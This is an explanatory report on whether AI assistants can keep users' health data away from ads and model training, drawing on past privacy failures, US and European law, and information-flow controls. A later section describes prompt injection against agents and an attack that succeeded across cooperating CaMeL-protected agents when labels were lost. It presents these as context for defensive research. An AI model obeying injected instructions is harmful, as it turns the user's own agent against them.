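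Flo bought ads from Meta and used events that the SDK collected to define two of its target audiences. Witnesses also testified that Meta used SDK data in its advertising algorithms and machine learning models. The FTC made Flo tell the recipients to destroy users' health information, but destroying it would not change models already trained on it.

Facebook had trouble with a similar rule in the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. A researcher's quiz app collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, mostly friends of the people who installed it. He passed data to the firm, although Facebook's developer terms prohibited this. Meta's rule in the Flo case was supposed to keep sensitive data out, while this one was supposed to stop developers from passing data on. The company didn't check closely enough to make either rule work.

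New Mexico sued Meta over its public statements. On September 25, 2026, a jury found that the company had willfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Some of those statements were about hate speech and misinformation rather than privacy. On October 21, a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for more than 43 million violations of state law, and Meta plans to appeal, according to Compton (2026), *Meta ordered to pay $25B after jury finds it misled users*. That is about $580 per violation. Meta had argued that the state had proved no harm and that the right figure was between $345 million and $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*.

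An appeals court could cut the sum substantially, but the case is still important because the jury punished false statements about privacy rather than a leak itself. OpenAI now has its own rules about what advertisers may upload or report through its pixel. Meta's experience suggests that such rules accomplish little unless the company also inspects the data it receives.

### A link between two products

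The health insurer Blue Shield of California used Google Analytics to see how people used its websites. Between April 2021 and January 2024, the software's configuration allowed it to share some member data with Google Ads, according to a company notice quoted in SecurityWeek's *Blue Shield of California Data Breach Impacts 4.7 Million People*. The insurer does not appear to have intended this. The notice went to about 4.7 million people, nearly all of its members.

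Blue Shield cut the connection in January 2024 but did not discover the problem until February 11, 2025. Healthcare Dive reported that the company could not determine whose data had reached Google Ads because of "the complexity and scope of the disclosures", so it notified everyone who might have looked at their information on the affected sites over a period of nearly three years.

The failure involved a connection between two products of the same company, which makes this case more relevant to AI assistants than the health apps are. An AI company that also sells ads runs both the systems that answer questions and the systems that choose ads, and one wrong setting could link them. Blue Shield also failed to keep adequate track of the data, so it could not tell any individual member what had happened to her data.

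### Rewritten promises

A company can also end a separation openly by changing its terms. In 2008 Google bought DoubleClick, an advertising company that tracked people's browsing across many websites with cookies, small files used to recognize a returning browser. For years Google promised in its privacy policy not to combine that tracking with information that identified a person unless the person opted in. In June 2016 it replaced the promise with a statement that it might associate people's activity on other sites with their personal information, "depending on your account settings".

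OpenAI used nearly the same formula in November 2026 when it opened conversations about synced health data to model training. Google's 2016 change was gentler in one respect. It asked existing account holders to agree and was on by default only for new accounts, whereas OpenAI relied on its existing opt-out setting. Australia's consumer regulator sued Google, alleging that it had misled people about the change, but lost in 2022 when the court found that Google had sought users' consent.

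The news organization ProPublica reported Google's change in October 2016, four months after it took effect. By then people had already been clicking through the request, and the old wording appeared only in archived copies of the policy.

When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in 2014, the messaging service's co-founder Jan Koum told users that "nothing" would change for them. That promise lasted until August 2016, when WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and some information about their activity with Facebook, which could use them to suggest friends and show more relevant ads. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for ads.

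The European Commission had approved the merger after Facebook said it could not reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically. In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information, because it found that matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. The fine did not reverse the merger, but it showed the danger of relying on a company's account of what its systems cannot do, since engineers can later build what did not exist when the company made the promise.

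### Phone numbers given for security

People gave Facebook and Twitter their phone numbers to protect their accounts, usually to receive login codes. Both companies also used the numbers for ads.

In *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*, Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues (2019) used Facebook's own advertising tools to test whether it used phone numbers provided only for login security to target ads. They added such a number to an account, and within weeks an advertiser who uploaded that number could reach the account. In July 2019 the FTC included the practice in a much wider settlement, under which Facebook paid $5 billion.

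Between 2013 and 2019, Twitter collected phone numbers and email addresses from more than 140 million people for security purposes, then let advertisers match them against customer lists. Twitter disclosed the practice in October 2019 and called it inadvertent. In May 2022, it agreed to pay $150 million, about $1 for each person whose information it had collected.

That explanation is plausible, and it makes the case worrying. A phone number looks the same whatever its owner gave it for. Unless a company records the purpose of each number and its ad system checks that record before using the number, the system will treat all phone numbers alike. Health information in a conversation has the same problem. Nothing in Dana's remark that she is eating fewer carbohydrates shows that it came from a discussion of her lab results.

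### New owners

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, made an app called Streams to alert hospital doctors to kidney injuries. The Royal Free hospital trust gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to develop and run the app. The UK's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not properly informed the patients.

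DeepMind promised never to link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 it announced that the Streams app team would move to Google, and the transfer took effect the following year after hospitals agreed to new contracts. There is no public evidence that Google connected the records to anyone's Google account, and the hospitals kept control of the data, so in that sense the promise may have held. But Streams had itself become a Google product, so a promise to keep its data away from Google products no longer made much sense. An independent panel that DeepMind had set up to review its health work also ended.

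The genetic testing company 23andMe had about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It had disclosed in its privacy policy that their personal information could be part of a sale, so selling the data did not strictly break a promise. Many customers evidently had not expected a sale, and about 1.9 million asked the company to delete their data. More than two dozen states went to court, arguing that the company could not sell genetic data without each customer's consent.

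23andMe's bankruptcy sale turned out better than many feared. A nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, the company's co-founder and former chief executive, outbid the drug company Regeneron with an offer of $305 million. It agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, including customers' right to delete their data, and a judge approved the sale in June 2025. Customers kept these protections because of the terms of the sale, and a different bidder in a less public bankruptcy might have offered worse terms. The risk of such a sale seems small for Microsoft or Google, whose assistants are minor parts of large, profitable businesses. It is larger for a company such as HealthEx, which connects health records to assistants.

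### A court order

OpenAI's policy was to delete conversations within 30 days after a user erased them. On May 13, 2025, a judge in the copyright suit brought by The New York Times and other publishers ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts, including temporary chats, so for months OpenAI kept copies of conversations that users had deleted.

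OpenAI fought the order and stored the preserved data separately, with access limited to a small legal and security team. Its duty to keep saving new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, though it still held data from the preceding months. The order did not concern advertising or training. Privacy policies usually contain an exception for legal obligations, but few users think about it.

A similar order would matter most to Dana after she disconnected her clinic, because it would prevent OpenAI from deleting the synced record as promised. A company can avoid this only by never storing the data. Microsoft takes this approach with connected records but not with conversations.

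### How often promises fail

The cases above are good evidence of how promises fail, but they can't show how often. A company that keeps its promise produces no complaint, settlement or news story. The number of cases also depends on how hard anyone is looking. If N companies make a promise, a share b of them break it, and regulators catch and pursue a share d of those,

number of cases = N × b × d.

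The FTC's cases against Flo, GoodRx, Premom, BetterHelp and Cerebral don't show how often health apps and services break their promises about personal data, because the share of offenders that regulators catch is unknown. If there were 20,000 such apps and services, these five cases could mean that 10,000 broke their promises and regulators caught one in 2,000, or that only five did and regulators caught them all.

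BetterHelp defended sharing data for targeted advertising as an "industry-standard practice" that some of the largest health providers routinely used, Healthcare Dive reported. This suggests the practice was common. The company had an obvious reason to portray itself as normal, but it was also in a position to know what others in the industry did.

Better evidence comes from researchers who choose a set of apps and then compare what each one sends with what its maker has published. Huckvale, Torous and Larsen (2019) did this with 36 popular apps for depression and quitting smoking, in *Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps for Depression and Smoking Cessation*. They found that 29 sent data to Google or Facebook for advertising, marketing or analytics. Twelve of the 28 apps that sent data to Google disclosed it, as did six of the 12 that sent data to Facebook.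 In this sample, undisclosed sharing was about as common as disclosed sharing. An undisclosed transfer is not always a broken promise, since a vague policy may promise nothing, but it would have surprised users just as much.

Tangari, Ikram and colleagues (2021) collected 20,991 health apps from Google's app store for *Mobile health and privacy* and found that 28 percent had no privacy policy. They also ran 15,838 of the apps with automated software and recorded the traffic. Only 3.9 percent of those apps transmitted user information, but an automated test probably misses data that an app sends only after a real person has signed up and entered symptoms. Of the transmissions of user information they detected, 47 percent complied with the app's privacy policy.

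The 53 percent can't all be counted as broken promises, because an app without a policy has made none. The figure also counts transmissions rather than apps, so one app that sends data often can affect it more than dozens that rarely do. Still, given both studies, the FTC's five cases are unlikely to be the only ones.

These rates are an imperfect guide to AI assistants. Most health apps come from small companies with few lawyers and little chance of attracting a regulator's attention, while OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have large privacy teams and much to lose. But this history also includes large companies such as Facebook, Google and Twitter. The study that found half of 42 chatbots sending conversation titles to trackers is more recent and more relevant, though sending a title to a tracker doesn't necessarily break a promise either.

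The known cases are also biased toward failures that outsiders can see. A researcher can record what an app sends to Facebook, because the data has to leave the phone. A journalist can compare two versions of a privacy policy. Facebook's use of phone numbers that people had provided for security was harder to detect, and Venkatadri and colleagues detected it only because Facebook let advertisers upload numbers and test who they reached. If OpenAI's ad system read a memory that its rules put off limits, the data would never leave OpenAI. The public record would look the same whether such failures were rare or common but mostly undetected.

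Even the known failures took years to surface. Flo's app sent data for at least two years and three months before the news article exposed it, and GoodRx shared data for about three years before the consumer watchdog did the same. Blue Shield took almost four years to discover what its website had been doing since April 2021, and Twitter's practice lasted about six years. These are only the cases that came to light, so the typical delay may be longer. If an accidental leak had begun the day ChatGPT Health launched and took as long to surface as Flo's, the public would learn of it in spring 2028.

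## What can law and contract enforce?

Sara Geoghegan of EPIC reasonably warned that OpenAI could change its terms at any time, because the United States has no general privacy law that applies where HIPAA doesn't. But a company usually can't apply looser terms to data it has already collected, and some states require consent before it uses health data for a new purpose. These rules are hard to enforce, partly because Dana can rarely sue.

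### A promise becomes a duty

The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A company that promises to protect Dana's blood test therefore has a legal duty to do so, even if it had no other duty to protect it. If OpenAI's ad system read her synced A1c result despite such a promise, the FTC could charge the company with deception.

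Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't mention health data or inferences, so how well it protects derived data depends largely on the wording of the company's promise. OpenAI now tells users that it may train on conversations about synced data, so training on new ones would be hard to call deceptive. The FTC could still call it unfair, but it would have to show that the training causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

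Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation, and in 2021 the Supreme Court, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, took away the agency's main way of recovering customers' money in court. The FTC typically gets a 20-year order, with fines if the company violates it. It can also make a company destroy models built with improperly obtained data, which an AI company might fear more than a fine. It did this with the photo app Everalbum in 2021.

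### Changing the rules after the game

In the leading case on rewritten privacy terms, Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading lessons, had promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. According to the FTC, in April 2003 it began renting out customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, along with the age ranges and sex of their children. In June it revised its policy to allow this, and until July 1 it kept renting information it had collected under the old policy.

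The FTC brought three charges against Gateway. The first two were that its original promise was false and that its failure to announce the change was deceptive, because it had promised to notify customers. The third, which matters most for AI assistants, was that applying the new policy to old data was unfair in itself, whatever the new policy disclosed. "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," said Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau.

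Gateway settled in 2004 without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) explains that the company could not share information collected before June 20, 2003 unless each customer opted in. The same condition applied to any later material change, meaning one important to customers. Gateway also gave up its $4,608 profit from the rentals.

In February 2024 the FTC applied this reasoning to AI. Its *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for companies to loosen their terms so they can train on users' data and announce the change only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment." The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) concluded more firmly that material retroactive changes require affirmative consent. VentureBeat thought the warning came late, since Google had already updated its policy in July 2023.

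The Gateway principle is well established at the FTC, which applied it again in 2023 against 1Health, a genetic testing company. But its legal force is limited because the warning was a blog post and a settlement binds only the company that signs it. A company with OpenAI's resources might prefer to challenge the principle in court rather than settle.

### Old conversations and new ones

OpenAI's change of November 19 affects three kinds of data differently.

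Suppose Dana discussed her blood test in August, when the July promise kept such conversations out of training. OpenAI has not ruled out training on that conversation now, and doing so would closely resemble what Gateway did. The FTC would have a stronger case than one based on unfairness alone, because it could also argue that the July promise had turned out to be false.

Geoghegan is mostly right, at least under federal law, if the user first connected her clinic in December, after the change. The terms in force when OpenAI collected her data allowed training on it, and the FTC would have to show that the default was unfair or that people couldn't be expected to find it.

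The third case is a December conversation about a lab result that Dana synced in August. The conversation is new, but ChatGPT's reply repeats a number she shared when OpenAI was promising not to train on conversations that used it. She might never have connected the clinic without that promise. OpenAI could reply that the synced record itself is still protected and that she chose to start a new chat under new terms. The Gateway order does not settle this, because it concerned renting out a mailing list, which creates no new data. Dana seems to have the better argument, since the July promise covered future conversations as well as the record.

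Two parts of the Gateway case fit OpenAI less well. Gateway had promised to notify customers of changes, but OpenAI made no such promise. The injury is also harder to show. Gateway's customers got unwanted mail and phone calls, while training on Dana's conversation would probably cause her no harm she could identify. Anyone who knows about the setting can turn training off, and a better health assistant is a benefit. The FTC would have an easier case if OpenAI used the old conversations to choose ads, because the injury it alleged against Gateway was unwanted marketing.

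Dana could try to sue for breach of contract herself. But US courts have often treated privacy policies as notices rather than contracts, and customers usually have to prove a financial loss. OpenAI's 2025 terms for US consumers also required individual arbitration for most disputes. They limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the last 12 months' fees, so a user on the Free plan would have little to gain.

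### A rule that requires only notice

The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), whose amended version has been in force since July 2024, covers health records that HIPAA doesn't. It applies to makers of "personal health records", which must be able to draw information from multiple sources and be managed mainly for the individual. A tool that combines Dana's clinic records with her watch data fits that description well, but an ordinary chat that mentions a headache probably doesn't.

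The rule covers more than hacking. Sharing health information without the user's authorization is a breach, and the FTC says a company may also commit one by obtaining data for one purpose and using it for another that the user did not authorize. The FTC also counts derived data, such as health information that a company infers from location or recent purchases. Under the FTC's reading, training on Dana's August conversation could be a breach even if nothing left OpenAI's servers.

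The FTC considers a use of health data authorized if it matches the company's disclosures and people's reasonable expectations, and if people had a "meaningful choice". It does not accept disclosures buried in long privacy policies. An opt-out setting that most people never open could fail this test.

If a breach occurs, however, the rule only requires the company to notify the affected users within 60 days, as well as the FTC, and the media if the breach affects 500 or more residents of a state. It doesn't ban any use of the data or require consent. It does allow fines for a first violation, which Section 5 generally does not, so a company that misused data and didn't report it could be fined for failing to notify.

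Two of the five commissioners voted against the amendments, according to Inside Privacy. They argued that Congress meant "health care provider" to cover doctors and hospitals, and that the FTC had stretched the term to include app makers. They asked whether the rule would cover a gas station whose loyalty app records purchases of Advil. The majority answered that an app must relate "more than tangentially" to health, but the dissenters objected that the rule does not contain this limit.

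This dispute matters less for Dana's clinic records than for her other data. The dissent accepted that the older rule covered GoodRx because GoodRx received prescription information from pharmacies, so an assistant that imports lab results from a clinic should be covered under either reading. The majority's view gives more protection to what she types and what her watch records, but it may not last, because Andrew Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who voted no, was running the agency by 2025.

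### Washington and Nevada

The strongest state law, the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023), forbids a company from collecting health data unless the consumer consents to a specific purpose or the company needs the data to provide something she asked for. The Act defines "collect" to include inferring, deriving or otherwise processing data, so training a model on Dana's conversation would count as collecting it.

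The act also requires consent to be opt-in, and a company can't get it by having people accept general terms of use. If Dana lives in Washington, a default setting that allows training doesn't look like consent under this definition, so OpenAI would need another justification. It could argue that training is necessary to provide the assistant she requested, but ChatGPT can explain her blood test without being trained on the conversation. It could also argue that it removes identifying details first, but the act exempts de-identified data only if nobody could reasonably link it to a person or use it to infer information about them, which is a demanding standard for a conversation.

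Before a company uses previously collected health data for a purpose missing from its policy, the act requires it to disclose that purpose and get consent. OpenAI's November notice acknowledges that some information in Health may fall under the Washington and Nevada laws, but it describes no separate consent for training.

Washington's definition of health data covers proxies and inferences, including those made by machine learning. The Washington State Attorney General's Office gives the example of a retailer that used shopping habits to assign customers a "pregnancy prediction score". That score is health data even though the purchases weren't. Purchases that a company doesn't use to identify anyone's health status remain ordinary data. A system that labels Dana "likely diabetic" is therefore covered, but one that only predicts she will click on a low-carbohydrate meal kit, without connecting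 this to her health, might not be. Her case is stronger because the clue began as a remark about her own lab results and did not come purely from shopping data.

Washington also lets individuals sue, by making any violation an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law. They must still prove that the violation injured their "business or property", as the older law requires. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber could argue that she didn't get the privacy she paid for, while a free user would find it harder to show a loss. The first lawsuit under the act, filed in February 2025, accused Amazon of collecting location data through code in other companies' apps. No court appears to have decided whether the act covers training an AI model.

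Nevada's law resembles Washington's but is narrower. The Nevada Legislature also requires "affirmative, voluntary consent" before a company uses health data for a purpose that its privacy policy doesn't mention. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *(Health) Data is What (Health) Data Does in Nevada*, the law protects only information that a company uses to identify someone's health status, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. The definition, reproduced in FindLaw's *“Consumer health data” defined*, includes data inferred by an algorithm but excludes shopping habits and interests unless the company uses them to identify a person's health. It probably wouldn't cover a profile that lists Dana as interested in low-carbohydrate cooking.

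The two states also set different deadlines for removing data from backups, up to six months in Washington and two years in Nevada. Neither law mentions a trained model's parameters, so it is unclear whether deleting Dana's data would include removing its effect on a model.

### California

California splits the subject between two laws. The older one, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, treats consumer software as a health care provider if it is designed to maintain medical information so that people can manage that information or their health conditions. A service that imports Dana's records for that purpose has a good chance of qualifying, though a company could argue that a general chatbot was designed for something else.

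If the act applies, then without the patient's authorization a provider may not use medical information for marketing, or for any purpose that isn't necessary for her care. That would seem to rule out ads and training by default. Patients can sue, and they can claim $1,000 without proving any loss if a company negligently releases their information. But the act covers information that a provider holds or that comes from one, so it applies more clearly to Dana's lab results than to a guess based on her sleep.

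The California Consumer Privacy Act covers much more data, including inferences that a company draws to profile someone. Since 2025 it has also specified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of reproducing it. State regulations require consent for uses that people would not reasonably expect. Consumers also have a right to limit the use of their health data, but they have to exercise it, and it does not cover data that a company uses without trying to infer anything about them. Individuals can sue only over certain security breaches, so enforcing the rest is up to the state.

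The table compares the US rules.

| Rule | Does it cover inferences? | What a new use of old data requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Only if a promise covers them or their use is unfair | Opt-in consent, in the FTC's view | FTC |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | Yes, according to the FTC | Authorization, or else notice of a breach | FTC |
| Washington | Yes, including proxies | Opt-in consent | State and individuals |
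| Nevada | Yes, if used to identify health status | Affirmative consent | State |
| California medical privacy act | Uncertain | Patient's authorization | State and individuals |
| California consumer privacy act | Yes, if used to build a profile | Consent, if the use is unexpected | State, and individuals after some breaches |

### Congress and the FTC in 2026

In November 2025 Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would set national privacy rules for health data that smartwatches and apps collect outside HIPAA. It does not appear to have become law. Until Congress passes such a law, users of the same assistant can have different protections depending on where they live.

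The FTC has shown interest in advertising in AI chats but has taken no known enforcement action. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from users and what they do with the information people share. The orders were for a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. In their letter a month later, EPIC and 35 other groups asked the FTC to suspend Meta's plan to use chatbot conversations for ads, partly by enforcing its earlier orders against Meta. They relied on those earlier orders because the FTC can fine a company for violating one. Meta went ahead in December, and there is no public sign that the agency tried to stop it.

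### Europe starts from the purpose

OpenAI's January launch excluded the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The company gave no reason, and the connections to medical records worked only in the United States anyway. But European law would have made the product harder to offer in those countries.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. For a consumer app, the most likely exception is explicit consent to a specified purpose, which an untouched default setting does not provide. Under a separate principle, purpose limitation, a company may not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it originally stated. To judge compatibility, the company must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is and what could happen to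 the person. Choosing Dana's ads clearly has little to do with explaining her lab result. Improving the assistant that explains lab results is more closely related, but training on health conversations would still need an exception to the ban.

In the United States, a company can generally use data unless it has promised not to. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using data, and rewriting a privacy notice doesn't create one, so Geoghegan's warning would be wrong in Europe for both new and old health data.

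European courts have also extended the definition of health data to inferences. In October 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and may be for someone else. A note that Dana avoids carbohydrates is weaker evidence of a health condition than an order for medicine, so it's uncertain whether the ruling would cover it.

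Europe allows some AI training on personal data. In May 2025 a court in Cologne let Meta train its models on adult users' public posts, with a right to opt out, and that November the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make training easier to justify. But public posts are very different from private conversations about a blood test, and even a strict law needs a regulator willing to apply it to a large American company.

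### Google's bargain over Fitbit

The strongest separation on record between health data and advertising came from a merger review. In 2019 Google agreed to buy Fitbit, a fitness tracker maker, and the European Commission worried that Fitbit's data would strengthen Google's hold on online advertising. The Commission approved the deal in December 2020 on conditions that include keeping that data separate from Google's advertising for ten years.

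Google may not use health and wellness data from Fitbit's devices, or from other wrist-worn wearables, to target ads at people in the EEA. The ban covers sensor readings, including location, and details that users type in. It applies to ads in Google's search results and ads it places on other websites. Google must also store the health and wellness data in a "data silo", separate from the data it uses for advertising. Other Google services, such as Search and Maps, may use the health and wellness data only if the user has a real choice to refuse.

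An outside trustee monitors compliance and can examine Google's records, staff, facilities and technical information. Google can't change the conditions by itself. If it breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and can revoke approval of the merger. None of the AI companies has accepted comparable terms for connected records.

A group of economists argued before the decision that the ad ban would not be enough, because Google could also profit from health data in other businesses, such as insurance. Australia's competition regulator rejected a similar offer from Google the same month because it did not believe it could monitor and enforce a long-term promise in such a complex industry. The conditions also do not cover model training. On their own, they would not stop a European user's Fitbit readings from shaping how a health coach answers other people,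 even if Google kept those readings out of its ad systems.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any breach since the deal closed in January 2021. That is encouraging but limited evidence of compliance, because the trustee reports to the Commission rather than the public. In 2023 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in three countries alleging that Fitbit forced users to agree to transfers of their data outside the EU, which the ad ban doesn't cover. Google has also been moving Fitbit users to Google accounts, so more of the data that must be kept separate now belongs to the same login.

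The ad ban expires in January 2031, unless the Commission uses its power to extend it for up to ten more years.

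## Can technical barriers guarantee the separation?

Engineers can build a barrier that stops an ad system from reading Dana's lab result. It is much harder to guarantee that her ads would be the same if her blood sugar were normal, because the assistant is supposed to use the result and the ad system may read what the assistant writes. The same problem arises when a company trains a model on her conversations.

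### The same ad whatever the record

Computer scientists call the stricter guarantee noninterference, a standard that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. A system meets it if changing the secret inputs never changes what an outsider can observe. With H for the health data and X for everything unrelated to it, as before, and A for the ad,

P(A | X, H) = P(A | X, H′) for every X, H and H′.

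This condition is the negation of influence, and it fails if even one record changes the probability of one ad. For training, A would be the finished model instead of the ad.

An ad system meets this standard if it reads nothing that the record has affected. Suppose instead that it reads ChatGPT's replies but never the record. ChatGPT leaves the pasta bar off the restaurant list 90 percent of the time with Dana's real record and 30 percent of the time with a normal one. The ad system shows a meal-kit ad 20 percent of the time when the pasta bar is missing from the list and 5 percent of the time otherwise. Dana would then see the ad 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5 percent of the time with her real record, and 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 percent of the time with a normal one.

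These rates are invented, but the same calculation works for other rates. The 9-point gap is the effect of the record on the reply (0.9 − 0.3) multiplied by the effect of the reply on the ad (20 − 5 points), so it disappears only if one of those effects is zero. Connecting the record would be pointless if it never changed a reply, so the company has to keep replies, and anything made from them, out of ad selection.

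Microsoft researchers encountered the same difficulty with AI agents. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) called full noninterference "too restrictive" because an agent that had read anything secret could no longer take any action that outsiders might observe.

Health information can also get out through Dana's own behavior. She reads the restaurant list, thinks about her diet, and asks for a low-carbohydrate recipe the next day. Software can't tell whether the lab result prompted the request. To block this path, a company would have to ignore everything she does after seeing a health-informed reply, so a realistic guarantee can't cover what she chooses to reveal.

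### Encryption and separate storage

OpenAI encrypts all ChatGPT conversations at rest (on its disks) and in transit (between computers), and adds further encryption for connected health information. This protects Dana from someone who steals a disk or taps a network. But OpenAI's software still has to be able to decrypt her record, because a language model can work only with decrypted text. Encryption could keep out the ad system if only the health system had the keys, but OpenAI's launch posts don't explain which systems hold them.

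Separate storage closes more routes. OpenAI's January design let information move from ordinary chats into Health but not back. Military computer systems have long used a similar rule, under which public information may enter a secret file but secret information may not leave it. Under OpenAI's design, a restaurant list in an ordinary chat could not depend on Dana's A1c unless she typed it there. The one-way rule and the ban on ads and training inside Health together came fairly close to noninterference.

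However, the barrier protected only the data inside it, and most health conversations took place elsewhere. When OpenAI removed the barrier in July for convenience, it had to rely on rules about how each system may use the data, which are harder for outsiders to check.

Even a wall is only as good as its upkeep, as Blue Shield's experience with Google Analytics shows.

### Permission prompts

A prompt lets Dana decide whether ChatGPT may open her record for a particular question. If she refuses, the record can affect the reply only through notes and earlier conversations, so refusing prevents most of its influence.

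Few people will refuse every permission request. Costa and colleagues warn that repeated requests cause "confirmation fatigue", in which people approve without reading. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always allow" button that ends the requests for supported actions, and a default setting that approves "low-risk" actions automatically. It lists sharing health information with another service among the actions that may need more review. OpenAI does not specify whether reading a health record counts as low-risk.

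The prompts also leave out later uses of the answer. OpenAI keeps app permissions separate from the settings for memory, personalization and model training. When Dana approves a request, she decides whether ChatGPT may read her lab result to answer her question. The prompt doesn't ask whether the answer may be used for training or to help choose an ad. A prompt that did would be much more useful here, but the software would first have to know that the answer came partly from her record.

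### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow tracking supplies that knowledge. The software attaches a label to each piece of data and works out a label for anything made from it. One kind of label lists who may read the data. If a reply draws on two sources, only people or systems that may read both sources may read the reply:

readers(reply) = readers(record) ∩ readers(question).

Suppose only Dana and her assistant may read her health record, while the ad system may also read her question about restaurants. If the assistant uses both to suggest restaurants, the ad system may not read the suggestions, even though they contain no medical words, because it may not read the record. A filter for sensitive topics has to infer sensitivity from the wording, but a label depends only on where the text came from. If ChatGPT saves a note about carbohydrates from that chat, the note gets the same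 label, and so does a recipe based on the note three weeks later.

Two well-known designs, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES (built by Costa and colleagues), track information this way in AI agents. Both mainly defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, extracts what the program needs from the untrusted material. The software that runs the program records each value's sources and permitted readers, then checks them before every tool call.

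To draft the email asking Dana's manager for Thursday afternoons off, the program would look up her appointments. If the draft mentioned the diabetes clinic, that text would carry the calendar entry's label, which doesn't list her manager as a reader. The software would block the email or ask Dana, without judging whether the mention was embarrassing.

FIDES is more flexible. It hides restricted data from the planning model behind placeholder names, but the model can open a placeholder if it needs the content. Opening one restricts what the agent can do afterwards.

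These protections make agents less useful. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 tasks in a benchmark called AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. With its rules on, FIDES stopped every real attack, while 152 succeeded against an undefended agent. But when there was no attack, FIDES completed 59 percent of office tasks, compared with 75 percent for the undefended agent. In banking, it completed about 53 percent, compared with 99 percent. FIDES did better with a stronger model, completing 68 percent of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 and 41 percent with GPT-4o.

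CaMeL shows a similar pattern. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on professional tasks that required several agents to cooperate. It lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They turned off the rules about who may read what, so the drop comes from planning without seeing the data, and a health ring-fence would probably make it larger. CaMeL also takes more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a typical task needed about 2.8 times as much input text as it did without a defense.

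Labels can also reduce how often people have to approve an agent's actions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that agents with labels are usually compared unfairly with undefended agents, which in practice need a person to approve risky actions. An agent with labels has to ask only when an action might break a rule. In their tests, even a basic version needed up to a third fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks.

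Labels leave several gaps in keeping health data out of ads. FIDES controls where data goes, but not what outsiders can infer from the agent's choices. If Dana's agent reads her record and then opens a shop that sells glucose monitors, the visit reveals her condition even though the agent copied nothing from the record.

FIDES also lets a company make exceptions for answers that carry very little information, such as yes or no. This makes sense against prompt injection, because an attacker can't do much with a single word. But an advertiser would want the yes-or-no answer to "Does this user have diabetes?"

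Labels can also get lost. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each of three cooperating agents separately with CaMeL, but an attack still succeeded because text that one agent treated as untrusted reached another as a trusted instruction. They fixed this by making the agents pass the labels along with the data. An assistant, its memory and its ad system would need to do the same, and the label would have to survive every summary and database in between. The label can also be lost when Dana types the information herself, because FIDES normally treats what a user types as public. If she mentions carbohydrates in a new chat, the software has no basis for connecting the remark with her lab result.

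The opposite problem is that labels spread too widely. If a labeled note accompanies every question Dana asks, every reply inherits the label, including one about train tickets, and the company can't use any of her chats to choose ads. That would suit Dana, but the company would lose money and might start removing labels it considers excessive. Costa and colleagues point to research on identifying which earlier messages affected a reply and regenerating it from those alone, which would keep the label off the reply about train tickets.

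Finally, the company writes the rules. These designs assume that the agent's operator is honest and that the attacker is someone else. *Flowsh* (2026), a design for agents that run computer commands, lets data leave only if every recipient may read it. But it also describes a looser combination of rules that lets data go to an unauthorized reader if no attacker influenced the decision. That exception is sensible when Dana wants to email her own results to her sister, but it would not stop a company that deliberately sent them to its own ad system.

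### Letting outsiders check the code

Confidential computing addresses part of this problem by letting people outside the company verify what software handles their data. A special chip runs the software in a sealed area of memory that the rest of the machine can't read. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a key its manufacturer built in. Before sending a question, Dana's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a public list of approved versions. If it finds no match, it sends nothing.

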